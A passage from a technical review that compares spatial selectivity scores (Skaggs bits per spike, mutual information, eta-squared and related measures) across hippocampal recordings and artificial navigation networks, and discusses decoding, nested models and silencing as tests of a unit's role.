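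| Bits per activation and sparsity | All maps are nearly flat, or each unit is either silent or at one fixed mean level in every bin |
| Eta-squared and sparsity | All units have the same ratio of within-bin variance to squared mean |
| Eta-squared and bits per activation | Both of the two preceding conditions hold |
| Eta-squared and F, epsilon-squared or omega-squared | All units share the same steps and bins |
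| Eta-squared and mutual information | Tuning is weak, and the noise is bell-shaped with the same variance in every bin |
| Bits per step and mutual information | A unit emits a single event or nothing at each step, and events are rare |

The condition for eta-squared and sparsity comes from rewriting each score as a ratio:

$$\frac{\eta^2}{1-\eta^2} = \frac{B}{W}, \qquad \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} = \frac{B}{\bar m^2}.$$

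If $W/\bar m^2$ is the same for all units, $B/W$ and $B/\bar m^2$ rank the units in the same order. Among the example units, $W/\bar m^2$ ranges from 0.0008 for unit 2 to 12 for unit 1, so the two rankings were unlikely to agree.

Sparsity and bits per activation usually rank units the same way, but not always. The map 3.2, 1, 1, 1 has a sparsity of 0.73 and the map 0, 1, 1, 1 has a sparsity of 0.75, so by sparsity the map with the peak is slightly more selective. The map with the peak has 0.23 bits per activation and the map with the silent bin has 0.415, so by this score the map with the silent bin is more selective.

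The table omits coherence because it is the only score that depends on how the bins are arranged, so no condition on means or variances can make it agree with the others.

The last condition in the table describes neurons fairly well over short intervals. So in brain recordings, we should expect bits per second to track mutual information, but bits per spike to diverge from it whenever neurons fire at very different rates.

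### Simulated cells and 75 rat sessions

In *On Information Metrics for Spatial Coding*, Souza, Pavão and colleagues (2018) compared both forms of the Skaggs score and mutual information with decoding accuracy. They simulated eight types of cell on a track of 25 bins, with 30 trials and ten variants of each type. The types were an ordinary place cell, a place cell with a high baseline, a cell whose firing dipped in its field, one with several fields, one whose firing ramped, one without tuning, and two with a field on only some of the trials.

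To measure how well a cell's firing predicts position, they trained a decoder on all but one of the cell's firing rates, then had it guess the position bin for the one left out. They repeated this for every firing rate and counted the correct guesses.

Cells with the same decoding accuracy got very different scores. When decoding was 10% correct (chance is 4%), the ordinary place cell had about 2 bits per spike, while the place cell with the high baseline had about 0.01. Across all the simulated cells, only mutual information clearly correlated with the logarithm of decoding accuracy.

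The analysis covered 75 sessions in which rats ran along a linear track while electrodes recorded CA1 neurons. In an example session, mutual information accounted for 67% of the variance between neurons in log decoding accuracy, bits per second for 51%, and bits per spike for 0.7%. The three measures came in the same order over all sessions.

Souza and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each session by each score and compared the tops of the lists. For lists of up to 40% of the neurons, the bits per spike list typically shared under 20% of its neurons with either the mutual information list or the bits per second list. The latter two lists shared about 90% of their neurons. Two random selections of 40% would share 40% of their neurons on average, so at that length the bits per spike list favored neurons that tended to rank low on the other two scores.

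The scores likely rank units differently because of firing rate. Bits per spike was clearly higher for neurons that fired rarely, which offer little information in an average second. Mutual information and bits per second matched closely, as we would expect if firing is roughly Poisson. In the simulations, the trial-to-trial variation came largely from small changes in the position and width of the field, or from trials without a field, and bits per second did much worse. Souza and colleagues suggest that the recordings and simulations also differed because the rat recordings contained many classical place cells and probably lacked some of the simulated types.

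Network units are more like the simulations in this respect, because the variance of their activations need not depend on the mean. So the 90% overlap is poor evidence that bits per step would follow mutual information in a network.

The choice of score also affects comparisons between types of neuron. The recordings contained 2,093 putative pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of CA1, and 435 putative interneurons, which are inhibitory and often fire much faster. Interneurons scored far lower on both Skaggs measures, but the two types overlapped much more in mutual information and decoding accuracy. Souza and colleagues point out that earlier reports of higher spatial information in excitatory neurons could partly reflect this bias in the Skaggs measures.

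### What z-scoring against shuffles does

Souza and colleagues then shuffled the position labels within each trial 100 times and expressed each score as a z-score relative to its shuffled values. Mutual information hardly changed after this step, but both Skaggs scores now correlated with decoding accuracy about as well as mutual information did, and the rankings became more similar.

If shuffling leaves a unit's overall mean unchanged, bits per activation is bits per step divided by the same constant in the real data and in every shuffle. The constant cancels in the z-score, so the two forms have identical z-scores. For nearly flat maps, the factor $1/(2 \ln 2\;\bar m^2)$ cancels too, leaving the z-score of the between-bin variance. This is also the z-score of eta-squared if the shuffles keep the total variance the same. Z-scoring therefore removes the penalty for a baseline, but adds a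 penalty for unreliability and, as the previous section explained, a dependence on the length of the recording.

### Limits of the comparison with decoding

Souza and colleagues estimated mutual information by dividing each cell's firing rates into four activity levels, each containing a quarter of the rates. Four levels can convey at most 2 bits, but identifying one of 25 position bins takes 4.6 bits. With 750 firing rates per simulated cell, the sampling bias would be about 0.07 bits if the rates were independent.

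Equal-sized levels would not work for many network units. Unit 1 is silent on 15 of every 16 steps, so all three boundaries between its levels would be zero. Depending on how the software handles ties, its active and silent steps could end up in the same level, giving it a mutual information of zero. A separate level for silence would avoid this.

The test's design also favoured mutual information, because both the decoder and the mutual information estimate use the firing rate on every trial, whereas the Skaggs scores use only the average map. Souza and colleagues assumed that decoding accuracy represents a cell's true spatial information, but someone who wants to know how specific each spike is would not accept this standard. The scoring was also strict, because only exact hits counted and a guess in the next bin was as wrong as one at the far end of the track.

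### Bits per spike against F

Souza and colleagues did not test eta-squared or its relatives, but Zhang and colleagues compared bits per spike with the F ratio in rats and epilepsy patients. They used either circular shifts or a fixed threshold of 0.25 bits to decide which neurons met the bits-per-spike criterion, and always used circular shifts for the F ratio.

| Recording and test for bits per spike | Passed both | Only F | Only bits per spike | Both, if unrelated |
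|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, circular shifts | 69.4% | 14.1% | 4.6% | 62% |
| Rats, fixed threshold | 57.5% | 26.0% | 9.4% | 56% |
| Patients, circular shifts | 12.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2% |
| Patients, fixed threshold | 1.0% | 13.1% | 9.1% | 1.4% |

The last column is the product of the shares of neurons that passed each test, which is the overlap expected if the two tests were independent. With the fixed threshold, the overlap was hardly above this level in rats and slightly below it in patients. With circular shifts, the overlap in patients was about six times this level. The two scores therefore agree much better on whether a neuron depends on position than on how strongly it does.

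In both species, bits per spike correlated most strongly with the ratio of a neuron's peak firing rate to its average rate. F correlated more with how well the maps from odd and even trials matched. This fits the explanation above that bits per activation responds to contrast and eta-squared responds to reliability.

Finer bins also raised bits per spike and lowered F, while smoothing did the opposite. A fixed threshold on either score can therefore select different neurons when only the bin size or smoothing changes.

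### How the set of place cells changes

*Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells* (Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) compares four ways of deciding which neurons count as place cells. The Peak method requires the highest point of a neuron's map to exceed that of 99% of its shuffled versions. The Information method requires the neuron's mutual information to exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions. The Stability method requires a neuron's maps from the first and second halves of the session to match better than maps from randomly paired neurons. The Combination method requires a continuous field of suitable size that is active on at least 20% of the animal's runs.

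The methods were applied to calcium recordings from CA1 in four mice, made in eight sessions on a 200 cm virtual track. Populations of 100 neurons were also simulated, with randomly chosen field widths, peak heights and reliability.

| Method | Place cells, simulated | Place cells, mice |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Peak | 40.2% | 34.5% |
| Stability | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Combination | 10.2% | 3.9% |

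Only 1.1% of the mouse neurons passed all four tests, but no more than 3.9% could have, because the Combination method accepted only that share. The overlaps between pairs of tests are more informative. Of all neurons, 28.7% passed both the Peak and Information tests, compared with about 16% if the two had been unrelated, and most neurons with a significant peak also had significant information. No other pair overlapped significantly more than expected by chance.

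In simulations by Grijseels and colleagues, the sets of neurons accepted by any two methods overlapped more than expected by chance. They then looked for features of real neurons that the simulations lacked, and found some neurons whose fields moved, appeared or disappeared partway through the session. The Stability method rejects these neurons because their maps differ between the two halves of the session, but the Peak and Information methods can still accept them.

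These results compare complete procedures, so the scores alone don't account for all the differences. For example, the Information method would have accepted fewer neurons with a 99% threshold. Grijseels and colleagues recommend the Peak method for general use because it tolerates moderate variation in the fields and is stricter about false positives.

*INTENSE* compared the classic method, which computes spatial information from calcium events, with a test based on mutual information computed directly from brightness. The classic method found 8,246 place cells, and 40% of them also passed the mutual-information test. Of all the neurons that passed the mutual-information test, 60% were classic place cells. These percentages suggest that about 5,500 neurons passed the mutual-information test, about 3,300 of which passed both.

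The two methods agreed more often about neurons with more significant scores. Of the 100 neurons with the most significant mutual information, 94% were classic place cells. Of the most significant classic place cells, 84% passed the mutual-information test. The disagreements were therefore mostly about weakly tuned neurons. But any two related scores will agree better about extreme cases, so this pattern doesn't show that these two measure the same thing.

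The mutual information in *INTENSE* also can't capture every kind of dependence on position. To avoid dividing brightness into levels, the method converts the values to ranks, maps the ranks onto a normal distribution and computes the information from correlations. It represents position by the two coordinates, their squared distances from the centre and the product of those distances. These terms suit a single broad field, but the method could seriously underrate units with several fields. On our row of four bins, for example, a straight line and a parabola together would capture only a fifth of the variance between unit 4's bins.

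### What comparisons on network units exist

All these comparisons use real or simulated neurons. No study seems to have compared the same scores directly on the units of a navigation network. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers score units by how selectively they respond to one class of object. Object classes in these scores correspond to position bins.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared four such measures on AlexNet, an early image classifier. One measure compares a unit's mean activation for a class with its mean for all other images. Another, precision, is the fraction of the unit's 100 most activating images that belong to the class. The hidden unit that scored highest on the first measure reached 0.94, close to perfect, but its precision was only 0.11. Precision correlated weakly to moderately with the other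 three measures (0.15 to 0.38). As with unit 1, a large difference in means does not guarantee that a single activation is informative.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes networks trained with an added loss term that raised or lowered an index of class selectivity. Precision mostly moved with the index, but in one network the relationship became less consistent when the term strongly promoted selectivity. The paper suggests this may be because sparse activation can maximise the index without maximising precision. Training for one selectivity score may therefore weaken its agreement with others.

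Two scores can rank individual units differently without changing a study's conclusion. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) notes that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index. The researchers repeated their analyses with mutual information, which should score such units higher, and found qualitatively similar results.

### Specific firing or decodable position

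The scores disagree partly because selectivity can mean either specificity or decodability. A unit is specific if it is active in few places, so that an observer who finds it active can tell where the agent is. Decodability is how well an observer can work out the agent's position from the unit's activation at any moment, including when the unit is silent.

The two ideas come apart most clearly for small fields. Suppose a noiseless unit has one fixed activation in a share $f$ of the room and is silent elsewhere. It scores $\log_2(1/f)$ bits per activation, but its mutual information is

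$$f \log_2\frac{1}{f} + (1-f)\log_2\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

A unit that is active in only one of 400 equally visited bins scores 8.6 bits per activation, which measures specificity. Its mutual information, which measures decodability, is only 0.025 bits because the unit is nearly always silent. A unit that is active in half the room scores 1 bit on both measures, so the two scores rank these units in opposite order.

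Souza and colleagues worry that the Skaggs scores may have narrowed the study of spatial coding by selecting neurons that look like classical place cells. They argue that, from a decoding standpoint, any neuron that carries information about position could count as a place cell, whatever its firing rate or field shape. Unit 3 would then count as one. Grijseels and colleagues agree that a neuron whose activity ramps up along a track conveys substantial information, but they reserve the term "place cell" for neurons with a place field. They also doubt that a neuron active in a different spot on every run should count.

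Position can be fully decodable from a population whether or not its units are specific. Four hundred units that are each active in a different bin can identify the agent's bin perfectly, although each has almost no mutual information by itself. Nine unspecific units, each active in about half the room, can do the same if their patterns differ suitably, because nine on-off units have 512 possible combinations. Low mutual information is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a unit with a small field.

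A score can also favour specific units without penalising baselines. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) proposes Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which measures how much the distribution of a unit's activations for each class differs from the distribution over all inputs, and takes the largest value. The paper points out that a unit can score highly while having low mutual information, especially when there are many classes.

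With position bins in place of classes, the unit with a field in one of 400 bins scores 8.6 bits, the same as its bits per activation. Unit 2 scores almost 2 bits, whatever its baseline, because its activations in bin 1 hardly overlap with those elsewhere. Unit 1 scores only 0.26 bits because it is usually silent even in bin 1. This score is high for a unit that responds reliably to one small area, even if the unit is not silent elsewhere.

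Researchers can also report the two properties separately. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) does this for neurons in networks that process tables of data. In the paper, a neuron's saliency for a concept is high if few other neurons have as much mutual information with that concept. Its selectivity for the concept is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency across all the concepts tested. A neuron can therefore be highly selective for a concept to which it is only weakly related. According to the paper, selectivity tends to be higher when researchers test fewer concepts, much as the scores for position depend on the number of bins.

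## What a high score shows about a unit's role

A high score shows that a unit's activation varied with the agent's position in the recording. It doesn't show that position itself drives the unit, or that the network uses the unit to track position. The unit may be responding to what the agent sees in certain places, and a network can contain information about position that never affects its output.

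### Place units in networks that never learned to navigate

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for place cells in networks that recognise objects in photographs. They built a virtual laboratory room and moved an agent over a 17 by 17 grid of locations. At each location, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees between them. The networks processed each picture separately, with no information about movement and no memory of earlier pictures.

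Luo and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which apply small filters across an image, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They tested each network with its trained weights and with random weights. They mapped every unit's activation by location, ignoring heading, and looked for place fields that covered at least 10 pixels of the map and at most half the area.

Many units qualified, even in networks with random weights. Linear decoders trained on 30% of the locations could also estimate the agent's position at the others, with errors well below those from guessing at random or always choosing the centre. This was true of both trained and untrained networks.

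A likely reason is that pictures taken from neighbouring locations look alike, so a unit that responds to the picture will usually have similar activations at neighbouring locations, whatever its weights are. This is enough to produce a smooth map with differences between bins. Heading alone can't explain the maps, because the agent faced the same 24 directions everywhere.

Researchers who find position-selective units in a trained navigation network should also score the same network before training, because only the difference between the two sets of scores can be due to what the network learned.

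### Removing the highest-ranked units

Luo and colleagues then tested whether decoding depended on the place units. They ranked the units in a layer, removed a growing share from the top of the list, and trained a new decoder on the rest. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen units. The decoding error stayed fairly stable in both cases, and removing the highest-ranked units increased it no more than removing random ones.

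Removing the units with the largest coefficients in the original decoder clearly raised the error, so the test could detect a loss. The small effects of the other two removals therefore don't simply reflect an insensitive test. Even when the units with the largest coefficients were removed, decoding was still possible after a large share of the units was gone.

The place rankings used the highest activation in a unit's fields and the number of fields, which differ considerably from the scores discussed so far. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 would raise its rank by highest activation without changing its bits per activation or eta-squared. Ranking by number of fields can even reverse the order given by spatial information. Unit 4 has two fields and would rank above unit 1, which has one, although unit 1 has twice as many bits per activation. The result is therefore only indirect evidence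 about units with high spatial information or eta-squared.

eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an assessment of the findings as important but the evidence as incomplete. One reviewer thought the criteria for place cells were looser than common measures such as Skaggs spatial information. If each pixel is one location, a unit that is evenly active in its field and silent elsewhere could score anywhere from 1 to 4.9 bits per activation, depending only on which of the paper's field sizes it has. The same reviewer noted that most of the tuned units also depended on heading, unlike many cells in the hippocampus.

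Another reviewer suspected that distinctive patterns on the walls revealed the location, so the results might not hold in other rooms. The reviewer also pointed out that rodent place cells persist in the dark, where units driven only by images should lose their tuning.

A third objection was that training a decoder on position errors turns an object-recognition network into a navigation system. Training the decoder doesn't change the network's weights, so it can't have created the place units, but the decoder can combine their activations in ways that no part of the network does.

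In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said they were offering a null hypothesis, not a model of the brain. They argued that researchers should check whether a type of cell also appears in networks with no spatial purpose before claiming it has a special role. They defended linear decoding as a standard way to measure what information a population contains, and planned further tests with blurred pictures and different environments.

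The results support this cautionary point well. They give much weaker support to the claim that place cells are superfluous, because they come from a network that never has to navigate and so cannot show what place units do in one that does.

### Decoding from low-scoring neurons alone

Removing a group of units tests whether the remaining units suffice. Another test is to decode position from the group alone, as Climer and Dombeck did with thirds of their CA1 neurons. Decoding from even the least informative third located the mouse to about the nearest quarter of the track. Climer and Dombeck take this as support for the idea that a large population carries the hippocampal code for space, not only the neurons with the clearest tuning.

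This is only modestly better than guessing. If a mouse spends equal time everywhere on a straight track, always guessing the middle gives an average error of 25% of the track's length. The average error was only about 3 percentage points lower for the lowest third by bits per second, and about 7 points lower for the lowest third by bits per spike.

In the same recordings, well-tuned neurons mattered a great deal for decoding. The 304 neurons with significant place fields gave an average error of 7.0%, about the same as all 964 neurons together. The other 660, more than twice as many, gave an error of 20.9%.

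The number of units may explain much of the contrast with the object-recognition networks. Each third contained only about 40 neurons per session, while the last hidden layer of VGG-16 has 4,096 units. When thousands of units each carry a little information about position, the rest can easily compensate for the loss of a few hundred good ones.

### Training units to score highly

If a high score made units useful for locating the agent, training them to maximise the score should produce a good code for position. In *Higher-Order Spatial Information for Self-Supervised Place Cell Learning*, Deighton, Mackey and colleagues (2024) tried this training on recurrent networks that received the agent's velocity at each step. They never used the agent's true location as a training target. In one version, the training maximised the sum of all the units' bits per activation.

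This objective scores each unit separately, so it does not penalize redundancy. For example, with four noiseless units and four equally visited bins, the total score is 8 bits, or 2 per unit, whether all four units are active only in bin 1 or each is active only in a different bin. But a decoder could always identify the agent's bin from the units with different fields, and could guess it correctly only half the time from the units that share a field.

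Deighton and colleagues therefore devised a joint score for pairs of units. It uses the correlation between two units to divide their activity into a shared part and a part unique to each. Two units with the same field in one of four bins have a joint score of 2 bits, the same as either unit alone, while two units with fields in different bins have a joint score of 4 bits. The second version of the training maximised a single number that summarises the joint scores of all pairs. The joint score is somewhat provisional, since some combinations of activations leave parts of the formula undefined and there is no proof that the score can't be negative.

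They then decoded the agent's position from which units were active, ignoring how active they were. Networks trained on the joint score consistently gave smaller errors than those trained on the Skaggs score. In an easier test, where only the quarter of the arena had to be decoded, networks trained on the joint score had an advantage of nearly 10% with 16 units, but the two kinds of network did about equally well with more units. This fits the four-bin example, because with more units, some are likely to end up with different fields even if training doesn't encourage it.

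When the agent reached the same place by two different paths, the final activations differed less in the Skaggs-trained networks than in the jointly trained ones. The average difference was 0.004 for the Skaggs-trained networks and 0.022 for the jointly trained ones, compared with 1.024 before training. Part of this advantage may come from shared fields. If most units are active in the same few places, they are inactive at most endpoints whichever path the agent takes, which lowers the average difference.

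### Selective units and output weights

A trained network's outgoing weights give some idea of which units its outputs depend on. Kanitscheider and Fiete made an early comparison of these weights with spatial selectivity in 2016. Their network had to estimate the agent's location and identify which of 100 familiar environments it was in. Units with lower spatial selectivity tended to have stronger connections to the outputs that identified the environment.

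Some units with low scores were therefore important for a part of the task that a map of one environment doesn't reveal. Kanitscheider and Fiete compare them to "context cells" in the hippocampus. Units with low selectivity in one environment also tended to have low selectivity in others. A researcher who kept only the most selective units could miss much of what the network uses to tell environments apart.

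The comparison doesn't cover the two outputs for location, so selective units may still have mattered more for those. A large weight also doesn't always mean a large effect, because the unit's activation may hardly vary.

In another version of the network, the task was to locate the agent in environments it had never seen, and no output identified the environment. Kanitscheider and Fiete froze the hidden layer and trained new outputs to classify 100 environments. Late in each trial, these outputs were right almost 85% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. This shows that the hidden layer held information about which environment the agent was in, but not that the network used it. The network may well have done so, since locating the agent in a new environment probably requires some knowledge of the environment's shape.

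### When something else drives the unit

A unit driven entirely by speed, heading or view can score highly if that variable changes with position. Suppose an agent slows down near the walls, so its average speeds in four equally visited bins are 2, 6, 6 and 2, with a variance of 1 within each bin. A unit that outputs the agent's speed has a between-bin variance of 4 and an eta-squared of 0.8, the same as unit 3.

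More data won't correct this score. The unit will also easily pass a circular-shift control, because the control tests for an association between activation and position, and this unit has one. Split-half maps will match too, as long as the agent slows down in the same places in both halves.

A quick check is to compute the same score for the agent's behaviour. If speed has an eta-squared of 0.8 over the position bins, any unit whose activity rises or falls in proportion to speed will also have an eta-squared of 0.8.

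A more thorough remedy is to compare nested models, in which the larger model contains everything in the smaller one plus position. Morimoto, Fournier and Saleem (2025), in *A framework for disentangling spatial and visual neural representations*, applied this to neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. Their smaller model predicts a neuron's firing from what the mouse sees and how fast it runs. The larger one adds the mouse's position along a virtual corridor:

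$$\text{rate} = \exp(k_0 + k_{\text{vis}}\, x_{\text{vis}} + k_{\text{spd}}\, x_{\text{spd}} + k_{\text{pos}}\, x_{\text{pos}}).$$

Each $x$ stands for a set of predictors, each $k$ for the fitted weights, and $k_0$ sets the neuron's baseline. Position has one predictor for every 2 cm of the corridor, so the model can fit a profile of almost any shape.

They cross-validate both models, holding out a tenth of the trials at a time. The measure of success is the log-likelihood $L$, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the spikes that actually occurred. With $L_0$ for a model that predicts a constant firing rate, the spatial weight is

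$$w_{\text{pos}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{VS}} - L_0}{L_{\text{VSP}} - L_0},$$

where VS is the model with vision and speed, and VSP also includes position. If vision and speed improve the log-likelihood by 93 and adding position raises the improvement to 100, the spatial weight is 0.07. It is 0 if position adds nothing, and 1 if vision and speed predict no better than a constant rate. It can also fall slightly below 0 if adding position makes the predictions worse.

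The comparison only works if view and position are not perfectly correlated. In the corridor, two kinds of landmark each appeared twice, against a background that repeated at a different interval. Morimoto and colleagues swapped two landmarks on 8% of trials and left one out on another 16%. The visual part of the model covered only a limited window of the visual field, since a neuron in this area responds to only part of the scene.

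In a test on 2,444 simulated neurons, half of which had a position signal, the method found 48% of the neurons with the signal and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others. Without the trials that had swapped or missing landmarks, it found only 33%. With a background that repeated half as often, it found 16%.

In the mice, 76 of 367 neurons had a significant spatial weight, with an average of 0.074. Simulations with the same mix of backgrounds suggested that the method would detect about 31% of the neurons that have a position signal, so the true share could be up to three times higher. This estimate assumes the real signals were about as strong as the simulated ones.

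For network units, which may be negative and don't emit spikes, the closest equivalent replaces the log-likelihoods with the variance explained on held-out data:

$$w_{\text{pos}} = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{VS}}}{R^2_{\text{VSP}}}.$$

The unit that outputs speed now scores 0, because speed alone already predicts it perfectly.

This score assigns to view any variance that view and position could both explain. Suppose position alone explains 80% of a unit's variance, view and speed together explain 70%, and all three explain 80%. The spatial weight is then 0.125, even though adding view and speed to position gains nothing. Morimoto and colleagues note that one can also start from position and test what vision adds, which may suit the hippocampus better. Reporting both orders shows how much of the variance cannot be assigned.

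In the corridor example from the first section, the agent always faces east on the left and west on the right, so whichever variable comes first leaves nothing for the second to explain. No model can separate heading from position in such data. If the agent is simulated, the researcher can collect the missing combinations by making it cross the left half facing west.

The spatial weight also depends on what the smaller model includes. In the object-recognition networks, the picture determines every activation, so a complete visual model would give all their place units a spatial weight of 0. In a recurrent network, the whole history of inputs determines the activations in the same way. For a recurrent network, the smaller model should usually contain only the current view, speed and heading, because such a network can keep track of position by combining past movements.

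### Decoding and silencing

Decoders and nested models describe what a unit's activation is associated with. To find out whether a network relies on the unit, researchers have to change its activation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. One of the reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* made this point. To support a claim about the role of place units, researchers would need to silence the tuned units in a network that performs a navigation task and test whether it can still perform the task.

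Such a test can give a different result from decoding. Suppose four units each output the agent's distance from a wall, and the network estimates the distance by adding their activations with a weight of one quarter each. Silencing two of them halves the estimate, so the network estimates 30 cm when the agent is 60 cm from the wall. A decoder trained on the other two units would weight each by one half and make no error. Luo and colleagues trained a new decoder after every removal, so they measured whether the remaining units contained enough information, not whether existing connections could still use it.

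A unit can have an eta-squared of 1 even if all its outgoing weights are zero. A decoder may give this unit a large weight, but silencing it has no effect on the rest of the network.

How researchers silence a unit matters most when the unit has a high baseline. Setting unit 2 to zero removes its average activation of 10.5 along with the rise of 2 in bin 1. Later units then lose a large, steady input, which could disrupt the network even if the rise was unimportant. Holding the unit at 10.5 instead removes only its information about position. The comparison group should be random units with similar variance and outgoing weights, because variance and outgoing weights also affect how much damage silencing does.

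Martorell's language model navigated about as well when the units that tracked the agent's position were silenced. A result like this can mean that the network doesn't use those units, or that other units carry the same signal. Silencing larger groups can help distinguish these explanations.

If silencing a unit with a field in bin 1 causes errors mainly when the agent is in bin 1, the unit's role probably matches its map. Errors throughout the space would suggest that the unit does something its map doesn't show, or that silencing it disrupted the network in general.
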